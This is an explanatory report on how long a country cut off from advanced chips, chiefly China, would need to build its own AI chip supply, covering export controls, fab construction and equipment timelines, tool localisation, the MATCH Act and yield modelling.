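# How long it takes a country cut off from advanced chips to build its own: fabs, yields and chokepoint tools

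## What must a country cut off from leading-edge chips make for itself?

AI systems run on specialised processors, called AI chips or accelerators, that do many simple calculations in parallel. The supply chain for the most advanced ones spans the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to these chips and the machines that make them, and Japan and the Netherlands have also added restrictions. The compute gap is the difference in AI computing power between two countries. A country that can no longer import the best chips has to narrow this gap with chips it makes itself, which means building several industries that took decades to develop elsewhere.

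China is the main case, and it already has a chip industry. According to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), a summary of work by the research group The Substrate, China's processor manufacturing is three to five years behind that of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in making chips to other firms' designs. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is three to four years behind the leading memory makers. Following a single chip through production helps show how a lag in technology leads to a shortage of chips.

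### From a design to a working accelerator

A company such as Nvidia or Huawei first decides on the chip's architecture. Its engineers then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and to check the design.

The design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The fab coats each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, deposit new material and polish the surface, and the cycle repeats for each layer. These steps use very pure materials from a few firms. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Shin-Etsu and SUMCO for wafers, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo for photoresist, and Linde and Air Liquide for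 gases. Besides the machines, a fab also needs service engineers, spare parts and constant adjustment of the process.

Lithography determines how fine a chip's circuits can be. The most advanced lithography machines China can use in production are immersion DUV machines, which focus deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) through water. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. A fab without EUV can still use multipatterning, printing one layer in several passes, to make finer features than a single DUV exposure allows.

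Each generation of chipmaking is called a process node and has a label such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". These labels are commercial names that no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip, and they can be applied inconsistently. The research group Epoch AI describes N+3, a process from China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, as 7 nm in one passage and 5–7 nm in another. Transistor density is a better guide. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC's N3P process at about 224 million.

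Each finished wafer holds many copies of the processor. The fab's customer has the wafer cut into separate pieces, called dies, and an AI chip contains one or more of them. The yield is the share of dies that work. It falls as dies get larger or as defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre, goes up. A fab's size is usually given in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process.

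The processor needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made by a separate group of companies. They stack dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, often eight or twelve high. A packaging plant then mounts processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very dense copper wiring. This step, called advanced packaging, lets several pieces of silicon work as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large processor dies to eight stacks of HBM. A newer method, hybrid bonding, joins the copper contacts on dies or whole wafers directly, without solder, so far more connections fit in the same area. After testing, the package must go onto a board and into a server before it can be used as an accelerator.

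The table shows who dominates each step. The market shares come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, except the immersion DUV share, which comes from AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

| Step | Dominant suppliers | Main Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, 86% | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin |
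| Design software | Three vendors, 74% together | Empyrean |
| Lithography machines | ASML, 100% of EUV and 98.7% of immersion DUV | SMEE, Yuliangsheng |
| Leading-edge processor wafers | Taiwan, 92%, chiefly TSMC | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; the largest has about 57% | CXMT, XMC |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

Huawei has the broadest ambitions of the Chinese firms. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, wrote in September 2025 that Huawei wanted to own the production of processor dies, memory and packaging as well as the design.

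A chokepoint is an input that chip production requires and few suppliers can make. Akimitsu points out that such an input usually makes up a small part of the final product's cost, so a higher price hardly matters. The danger is losing the supply altogether.

A supplier's market share is a poor guide to how long it takes to replace. TSMC appears to dominate advanced packaging nearly as completely as ASML dominates EUV, yet Epoch AI counts packaging among China's strengths because firms such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. China has no such record in lithography. The Chinese lithography toolmaker SMEE, founded in 2002, has sold almost none of its 90 nm machines.

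### What the controls have closed off

Governments have restricted these steps one after another:

- **2019:** The United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. By the count of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, 33 of Huawei's 92 core suppliers were American. Washington also pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and none has entered the country since.
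- **May 2020:** The United States applied its foreign direct product rule to Huawei. The rule covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so it cut Huawei off from TSMC.
- **October 2022:** New US rules restricted chipmaking equipment and also AI chips above set levels of arithmetic performance and network bandwidth, among them Nvidia's A100. Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for Chinese buyers, and the United States restricted those too in October 2023.
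- **July and September 2023:** Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines.
- **December 2024:** The United States added HBM and further chipmaking tools. By Epoch AI's estimate, Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks.
- **January 2026:** Washington loosened one control. As Geopolitical Monitor reported, applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China moved from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Sales stalled all the same, and in August TrendForce, a market research firm, still considered shipments highly uncertain.
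- **November 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on the 19th. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "large" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

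Foreign fabs and packaging firms must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip, and the November rule also leaves designers in countries subject to the licence requirement with fewer ways to show otherwise. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around the earlier rules in 2024 by obtaining about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company.

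China can still import one older model of immersion DUV lithography machine, ASML's NXT:1980Di, but the MATCH Act, still a bill in early December 2026, would end those imports, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

### From wafers to computing power

A simple identity connects the factories to the compute gap:

yearly computing output = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × performance per chip

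If a chip contains several processor dies, the number of chips a country can make is the number of working dies divided by the number of dies per chip. The country will finish fewer if it lacks the memory stacks or packaging capacity for that many.

Chip output is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the theoretical computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The numbers below are invented and round, except for the die size and the number of memory stacks, which are similar to those of Huawei's Ascend 950 series.

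| Quantity | Assumed value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 10,000 starts per month | 120,000 wafers a year |
| Dies per wafer | 140, at 400 mm² each | 16.8 million dies |
| Yield | 50% | 8.4 million working dies |
| Dies per chip | 2 | Enough for 4.2 million chips |
| Memory | 4 million working stacks a year, 4 per chip | Enough for 1 million chips |
| Packaging | 2 million working packages a year | Enough for 2 million chips |
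| Performance per chip | 0.5 H100-equivalents | 1 million chips give 500,000 H100-equivalents |

With enough memory and packaging, the same processor wafers would have yielded 2.1 million H100-equivalents. Instead, three-quarters of the working dies go unused. Doubling the number of processor wafers would not raise output, because memory is the current limit. Doubling the memory supply would double output to a million H100-equivalents, at which point packaging would become the limit.

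With a fixed supply of memory, faster chips raise total output as long as each one needs no more memory than before. Designers can also work around a memory shortage. Epoch AI infers that Huawei used a slower, more plentiful kind of memory in the 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950, and intended the chip for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. This saves scarce HBM for the version that needs it most.

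Two adjustments for timing together cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 chip output using Chinese-made HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it. It also treats forecasts of a year's capacity as the level reached in December, since a growing factory makes less than that for most of the year.

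The H100-equivalent is an imperfect unit because it reflects peak arithmetic and leaves out memory, networking and software. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, scores far below the H100 on this measure, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that its fast memory may make it better than the H100 for answering users' requests. The unit probably overstates Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and gets less out of the hardware.

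### Yearly production and the installed stock

What a country makes in a year is its production. The installed stock is everything already available to it, wherever it came from, and for China the two are far apart. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 |
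| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Computing power rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

The last two rows are the least certain. For smuggling through the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk's total comes to more than an eighth of the world's AI computing power, whereas Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025. Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei. With the same exclusions, ChinaTalk's estimate falls to just under 6%.

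Production is the better measure of how far a country can get alone. More than a third of ChinaTalk's total is rented from foreign data centres, the supply that the November 2026 rule restricts. The row for Chinese companies also includes foreign work. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Counting only what Chinese fabs made would give a smaller number.

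A country that stops adding chips also quickly loses its share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the installed total tripled in 2025. At that pace, a country that held 12% of the total and added nothing would hold 4% a year later.

For the same reason, a new Chinese machine or chip changes the compute gap only once it reaches mass production, meaning steady commercial output at scale. A working prototype or even a first commercial product can come long before that. ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006, but chipmakers did not begin commercial production with EUV until 2019.

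## How long does it take to build a fab and equip it?

A chipmaker that can buy any tool it wants needs about two years to get from ground-breaking to its first production wafers, and most of that time goes into constructing the building. Equipment makes up over 80% of a fab's total cost, according to *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* by Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs for chipmakers. Export controls hardly affect construction, but they can hold back the equipment, and a fab can't produce chips if it lacks even one essential kind of machine.

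### From an empty site to the first wafers

A fab needs a large plot, free of earthquakes and well away from highways and railways, because small vibrations disturb the machines. It also needs a lot of water and power. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites estimates that a modern fab uses five million gallons of water a day. A leading-edge fab can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes.

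How long the design and permits take depends heavily on the country, as does the speed of construction. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives Exyte's figures, in months from the start of design:

| Region | Design and permits | Construction begins | Construction lasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6–13 months | Month 6 | 13 months | 19 months |
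| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 months | Month 7 | 16 months | 23 months |
| Europe | 10–18 months | Month 10 | 24 months | 34 months |
| United States | 14–20 months | Month 14 | 24 months | 38 months |

The first two stages overlap. Taiwanese builders break ground in month 6, even if some design work and permitting continue until month 13. They also work around the clock, and they have built so many fabs that they need fewer detailed drawings.

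Builders first put up the shell, or outer structure. Inside it they install the clean room, a sealed hall with filtered air, and the pipes and cables that supply gases, chemicals, purified water and power. Exyte measures construction time up to the plant's handover to its owner and does not give separate times for the shell and the clean room. A typical large fab has 40,000 square metres of clean room and 2,000 production tools, each of which needs around 50 connections, or about 100,000 in all.

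Tools can arrive while the fab is being built if the chipmaker orders them early. As a rule of thumb, the most complex machines arrive about a year after the order, and the wait grows when many fabs are expanding at once. In TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026), SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, gives longer tool delivery times as one reason the company spent $8.1 billion on expansion in 2025, more than it had planned.

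Technicians then install the tools, often in a finished part of the clean room while builders complete the rest. During the next stage, qualification, engineers run test wafers through each machine and adjust it until the results stop drifting, then do the same for the whole sequence of steps. A machine that works on its own can still fail in the full sequence, because small errors at one step spoil the next.

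Comparing Exyte's figures with VerWey's gives an estimate of how long installation and qualification take. VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production, which averaged 21 months in Taiwan and 30 in the United States between 2010 and 2020. Subtracting Exyte's construction times leaves about eight months for Taiwan and six for the United States. This estimate is rough because the two sets of fabs are different, and it is too low because some installation happens before handover.

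Building and equipping a leading-edge fab can take much longer in an unfamiliar place. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and moved in the first tools 20 months later, in December 2022. Volume production started only in the last quarter of 2024, about two years after that. The building went up faster than Exyte's American average, and nearly all of the delay came after it was ready for tools. TSMC blamed the delay on a shortage of workers skilled in installing chipmaking equipment.

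Once production begins, three months is a reasonable estimate for how long the first wafers take to pass through a fab at an advanced node. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps and returns to the same machines many times.

### What the historical record includes

VerWey's data cover 635 new fabs that companies built worldwide between 1990 and 2020. The average time from construction start to production was 682 days, or a little under two years. The regional averages moved apart over those decades:

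| Country | 1990–2000 | 2000–2010 | 2010–2020 | New fabs, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | – | 747 days | 675 days | 95 |
| Taiwan | 610 days | 703 days | 642 days | 27 |
| United States | 665 days | – | 918 days | 22 |

China also built very large plants quickly. It built 32 fabs that could start at least 100,000 wafers a month, taking 655 days on average. The rest of the world built 24 fabs of that size.

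These averages start at construction, so the time needed to get permits is extra. They also exclude expansions of existing fabs, though leading firms often add capacity that way. The averages make the typical attempt look faster than it was, because VerWey counted only projects that had reached production by December 2020. That excludes fabs that ran out of money or never got their tools, and it would also exclude a slow project begun in 2018 that was still unfinished at the cutoff.

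Foreign companies, including Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, owned and ran most of the large advanced fabs in China. They brought production processes that already worked at home, and they could order tools from any supplier. China's builders can work as quickly for SMIC or Huawei, but the 675-day average is a poor guide to how quickly a Chinese chipmaker could fill the same building with tools from a restricted list.

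Export restrictions have not stopped SMIC from expanding. TrendForce reports that the company added capacity for about 50,000 12-inch wafers a month in 2025 and planned about 40,000 more in 2026. Most of SMIC's output is on older nodes, for which foreign tools are easier to get, but it has had trouble getting even those tools on time. In November 2022, SMIC told investors that late delivery of a bottleneck tool would delay mass production at its new Beijing fab by one or two quarters.

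### How much of a fab China can equip itself

Before the controls tightened, Chinese toolmakers had about 10–15% of their home market. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* attributes this to low demand, because despite state support from 2014 on, Chinese chipmakers saw little reason to risk a production line on an unproven machine. After the controls gave them a reason to take that risk, the domestic share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to China's semiconductor industry association, as reported in van Gerven (2026), *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*.

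Estimates of the Chinese-made share of China's equipment purchases vary. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts it at 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025, and forecasts 39% by 2030. If the share kept rising by the association's ten percentage points a year, Chinese tools would make up half of purchases by 2027. At Yole Group's pace of about three points a year, China would still import three-fifths of its equipment in 2030.

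Both figures are averages over every kind of fab, and Chinese toolmakers have made most of their gains at mature nodes. A fab also needs all of its tools, so a 7 nm line that could get 95% of them from Chinese firms would still depend on imports for the other 5%. The table therefore lists each input separately. The 2025 shares come from the industry association, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

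| Input | Main foreign suppliers | Main Chinese suppliers | Domestic share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura | Over 40% |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | Over 40% |
| Cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron | ACM Research, Naura | No figure; growing steadily |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech | SiCarrier, AMEC | 25% |
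| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Several smaller firms | No figure; still early |

For comparison, the association puts lithography at 18%, and most of that is equipment for older nodes and packaging.

**Etching and deposition.** Most etching tools cut with a plasma of reactive gas, and some deposition tools lay down films only a few atoms thick. China's toolmakers are strongest in these two categories. Naura was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by sales in 2025, ahead of the American firm KLA. Its revenue for the first nine months of that year was 27.1 billion yuan, up from 6.1 billion in all of 2020. Buyers still have to wait for Naura's tools, because its orders stretch into 2027.

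China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) reports figures that AMEC's chairman, Yin, gave in August 2026: 54 types of tool, 26 of them for plasma etching, and more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines worldwide. A chamber is the compartment where a wafer is treated, and one machine usually has several. The average is about 40 chambers per line, or perhaps a dozen machines. AMEC has a real commercial business, but a dozen machines is a small part of a fab with 2,000 tools.

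The evidence for the most advanced nodes is thinner. Catenaa's *China surpasses targets in domestic semiconductor equipment production* says that an AMEC etching machine for 5 nm production has entered validation for TSMC's lines, a trial that may not lead to an order. The same article says that Naura's furnaces are on over 60% of SMIC's 28 nm production lines and that Piotech has a 30% share of one kind of deposition tool on lines of YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory. TrendForce (2026) reported in February that Naura had begun mass-producing 28 nm etching tools and that China was still working towards a breakthrough in 14 nm equipment. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips, so some of its lines are well ahead of what Chinese toolmakers could equip on their own.

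**Cleaning.** Fabs wash wafers between steps because a single particle can ruin a die. The main Chinese supplier, ACM Research, had $901 million in revenue in 2025 and expected up to $1.18 billion in 2026. TrendForce's industry sources say the rise of Chinese firms in cleaning is increasingly evident. Yole Group is more reserved, saying that Chinese tools are advancing steadily in wet cleaning but more slowly than in etching, deposition and polishing, where they are quickly replacing foreign ones.

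**Inspection and measurement.** These tools find defects and check the width and alignment of features too small to see with an ordinary microscope. A fab can keep producing for a while without the best ones, but its engineers find faults later, sometimes only when they test finished dies, and yields improve more slowly. Yole Group says that foreign suppliers still dominate high-end measurement. They also dominate ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker that industry observers link to Huawei, showed around 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025, including some for measurement, but tools shown at a fair can still be far from qualified for a 7 nm line.

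**Photoresist and other materials.** A fab uses up photoresist every day. Ma (2026), in *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*, quotes sources at leading Chinese chipmakers who see "significant progress" in the potential for domestic production. This is weak evidence because it comes from China Daily, a state newspaper, and concerns potential rather than output. Changing to a new photoresist takes time because engineers must retune the exposure and etching that follow. Stockpiling helps less than it does with machines because, as VerWey points out, many chipmaking materials have a limited shelf life.

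Since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers, and TrendForce reports a target of 70% for mature nodes by 2027. The rule gives Chinese toolmakers customers and production experience that they lacked. It could also slow individual fabs, because their engineers must get less-tested machines to work.

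Despite the growth of China's tool industry, SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software firm Empyrean called it "small, fragmented, and weak" in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. AMEC plans to cover more than 100 types of high-end tool within five years and to join the world's leading suppliers by 2035.

### Spare parts and servicing

Chipmaking tools wear out. Lasers lose power, pumps fail, and the parts of an etching chamber that face the plasma slowly erode. Toolmakers keep engineers near large customers to replace parts, recalibrate machines and update software. So a country can still depend on toolmakers after importing their tools.

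American rules restrict this support for advanced Chinese fabs, but the Dutch and Japanese rules have gaps. McGuire (2025) told a US House committee in November 2025 that these fabs could still get essential tools, components and servicing from those countries, and that this helped China keep its advanced machines running. Almost a year later, Chiu (2026) made a similar argument about lithography in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, writing that China relies on 343 deep ultraviolet machines for advanced chipmaking and that foreign firms still service them.

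If poorer maintenance reduced the time those 343 machines can run from 90% to 80%, their output would fall by a ninth, equivalent to losing 38 of them. Chinese makers plan to deliver only about 25 comparable machines in 2026 and 2027 combined. The 90% and 80% figures are invented for illustration, and nobody outside the fabs knows how far performance would drop. Chinese chipmakers already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running, so they would start with some experience.

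Chinese toolmakers also need foreign parts. American legislation lists possible chokepoints, including radio-frequency power generators, which create the plasma in an etching tool, and electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place. A machine counted as Chinese in the 35% figure may contain foreign-made versions of both, so the figure may overstate what China could build if foreign suppliers stopped selling them.

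### What the MATCH Act would cut off

Existing controls often depend on who the buyer is, so other Chinese companies can still buy the same machine. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese firms were aggressively buying advanced DUV machines that governments had barred only from particular companies. Michael Baumgartner, the House sponsor of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced it in April 2026 to try to close these gaps.

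*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, describes two main parts of the original bill. The first banned the sale of the most essential tools to anyone in China, including at least immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. The second restricted nearly every kind of export, servicing and technical support to all fabs run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC.

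The United States would first ask its allies to adopt the same controls. If they refused, it would apply its own rules to their companies. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the legal basis for this is that all these tools, including those of ASML and Tokyo Electron, rely on some American technology. A company that ignored the rules could be fined or lose access to that technology.

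Congress has softened the bill since April. *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a concession on cryogenic etching, which changes little because American rules already restrict those tools for advanced fabs. The immersion DUV ban survived in full. Lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing with a licence requirement. A June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), defines servicing broadly, as in-person or remote work that includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting. It exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China. It also treats Chinese toolmakers' plants as restricted facilities, which would threaten the supply of parts to Naura and AMEC.

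The bill has not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026. Semafor later reported that the White House opposed it and two related chip bills. In late November the Dutch government objected that the measure went too far and would hurt European industry, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Both chambers still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it.

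Faisal gives allies 150 days to align their controls, whereas the June version of the Act allowed 240. If the Act is signed at the end of December and the shorter period applies, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027. Chinese fabs therefore have several months to bring in machines and spare parts, and tools that arrive before the deadline can keep working after it. The Act would do most harm to fabs that are still waiting for tools. It would harm the others more slowly if Washington refused licences to service their tools.

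### A worked timeline

A simple formula gives the date of the first finished chips:

first chips = (building ready or last essential tool delivered, whichever is later) + installation and qualification + time in the fab + packaging and testing

The timeline below starts at ground-breaking in China, after perhaps six months of design and permits. It assumes Chinese builders match Exyte's figure of 13 months for Taiwan. Subtracting those 13 months from VerWey's Chinese average of 675 days, or about 22 months, leaves nine months for installation and qualification. Wafers then spend three months in the fab and two in packaging and testing.

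The table covers three kinds of restricted access. In the first, a foreign tool arrives six months late, the longer of the delays that SMIC expected in Beijing. In the second, the fab gets a Chinese tool on time but has to prove it in production, which takes 16 months instead of nine. The 16-month figure comes from SMIC's trial of a Chinese lithography machine, which began in September 2025, with use on production lines planned from 2027. An etching or cleaning tool would probably take less time. In the third, no supplier can deliver a usable version of one essential tool for five years.

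| Months after ground-breaking | Free access | Foreign tool six months late | Unproven Chinese tool | No usable tool for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building ready | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Last essential tool delivered | 13 | 19 | 13 | 60 |
| First production wafers started | 22 | 28 | 29 | 69 |
| First wafers finished | 25 | 31 | 32 | 72 |
| First chips packaged and tested | 27 | 33 | 34 | 74 |

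These are dates for first products. Mass production comes later, once the fab has its full set of tools and a workable yield.

A chipmaker can shorten some of these times. SMIC could avoid most of the seven-month delay in the third column by testing a new Chinese tool on an existing line while the next fab is under construction. Expanding into a finished building saves the 13 months of construction, so a chipmaker with free access to tools could produce its first chips in 14 months. A stockpile of tools has the same effect as free access until it runs out.

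Construction speed matters much less when a tool is missing. If China took 24 months to build a fab, as the United States does, instead of 13, the first chips would come in month 38 with unrestricted access to tools. In the last column, they would still come in month 74.

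## How long does it take to reach usable yields?

A new fab's first wafers contain very few working chips. If a wafer holds 140 dies of 400 mm² each and averages one fatal flaw per square centimetre, only two or three dies will work, enough for a single AI chip with two dies. At a quarter of that defect density, about 50 will work. The fab can make this improvement with the same machines and the same number of wafers, but its engineers usually need a year or more of production to learn to control the process that well.

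### From flaws to yield

Suppose that flaws land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, and that a single flaw ruins a die. Divide a die of area A into n tiny squares. Each square has a chance of about AD/n of containing a flaw, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − AD/n)ⁿ. As the squares shrink, this approaches the standard yield formula:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Here Y is the yield and A × D is the average number of flaws per die. Doubling the area of a die squares its yield, so a process that yields 50% on one die yields 25% on a die twice as large.

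Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for Huawei's Kirin 9020, a phone chip of 137 mm², or 1.37 cm². Solving the formula for D gives −ln(0.7) / 1.37, or about 0.26 flaws per square centimetre. An 800 mm² AI die made on the same process would have 2.1 flaws on average and yield about 12%. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Flaws per cm² | 137 mm² die | 400 mm² die | 665 mm² die | 800 mm² die |
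|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 14% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.26 | 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| 0.14 | 83% | 57% | 39% | 33% |
| 0.09 | 88% | 70% | 55% | 49% |

The simple formula probably underestimates the yield of large dies a little, because flaws tend to cluster. Several often hit the same die and leave its neighbours clean. Chipmakers therefore use more refined formulas. Murphy's model averages the yield over a range of defect densities. The negative binomial model, Y = (1 + AD/α)^−α, has a parameter α that gets smaller as clustering increases. If the phone chip still yields 70%, Murphy's model gives 17% for the 800 mm² die, and the negative binomial model with α = 2 gives 22%.

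A die with no fatal flaws can still fail because it runs too slowly or uses too much power. Parametric yield is the share of otherwise working dies that meet the speed and power requirements. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, considered it the more important yield figure for SMIC but said it was unknown.

### Smaller dies and imperfect dies

Huawei's Ascend 910C has two processor dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, because the 950 depends much more than the 910C did on dies from SMIC. At 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, the change has a large effect:

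| | 665 mm² die | 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 140 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 49 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| Working silicon per wafer | 9,400 mm² | 19,800 mm² |

Huawei gets 3.5 times as many chips from a wafer, but each has 40% less processor silicon. The last row is a fairer comparison. It shows that Huawei gets about twice as much working silicon, or 1.6 times as much if flaws cluster as in the α = 2 example. Small dies help most when a process is immature. At 0.5 flaws per square centimetre they would give four times as much working silicon as large ones, but at 0.09 only a third more. This helps explain why Nvidia, whose chips TSMC makes, can use the largest dies a lithography machine can print.

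*The $100 Billion Question* (2026), by the chip teardown firm TechInsights, suggests that Chinese designers could get reasonable yields by combining smaller dies with advanced packaging.

Another remedy is to sell partly defective dies. An AI processor contains many copies of the same computing core, so the manufacturer can switch off flawed ones. Nvidia does this routinely. The H100's die has 144 of these cores, and the main version of the chip uses 132.

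Suppose identical cores fill 70% of a die, and the chip can still be sold with one flaw in the cores but none elsewhere. At 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, allowing that one flaw would raise the yield of a 665 mm² die from 18% to 39%, and that of a 400 mm² die from 35% to 61%.

Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, could use some of its failed dies in lesser products. But a weaker chip may need as much memory as a perfect one, so this helps less when memory is scarce.

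### How engineers raise yields

Engineers improve a process by running wafers and tracing the failures. Inspection machines scan some wafers between steps, and electrical tests at the end show which dies failed. A ring of bad dies near the wafer's edge may come from uneven etching. A failure at the same place on every die suggests a fault in the mask, the master pattern that the lithography machine projects. Engineers cut open a failed die, examine the flaw under an electron microscope and work out which step caused it. Then they change that step's settings, such as temperature, gas flow or exposure, and run more wafers to see whether the change helped.

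If a wafer spends three months in the fab, engineers can test a change to an early step from start to finish only about four times a year. They can save time by running wafers through only some of the steps, but some faults appear only on finished chips.

Engineers also need a lot of wafers to test changes to the process. Suppose a new recipe cuts defect density from 0.26 to 0.24 defects per cm². The yield of a 400 mm² die rises from 35% to 38%, which adds about four working dies per wafer. Chance alone changes the count by five or six dies from one wafer to the next, so engineers would need roughly 15 wafers made with each recipe to be reasonably sure of the improvement. A process with hundreds of steps needs many such experiments.

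A large customer with small chips is therefore valuable to a fab. Small dies yield well enough to sell early, and the revenue pays for the wafers engineers learn from. Patel and colleagues compare Huawei's role at SMIC with Apple's at TSMC, where Apple's phone chips provide the first large orders for each new process.

Multipatterning makes usable yields harder to reach because each extra pass adds another chance of a flaw. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC's 7 nm process has more than 60 lithography layers. If 60 equally clean layers produced a total of 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, ten more would raise the total to 0.30 and cut the yield of a 400 mm² die from 35% to 30%. Extra passes also keep wafers in the fab longer, which slows learning. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, LaPedus quotes the consultant Sam Wang, who expects Chinese fabs to have both problems.

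TSMC's history shows how quickly yields can rise at an experienced company with unrestricted access to tools. According to AnandTech's 2020 article *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, TSMC's first 7 nm process, N7, had reached 0.09 flaws per square centimetre three quarters after high-volume production began. The company's 5 nm process had even fewer at the same stage.

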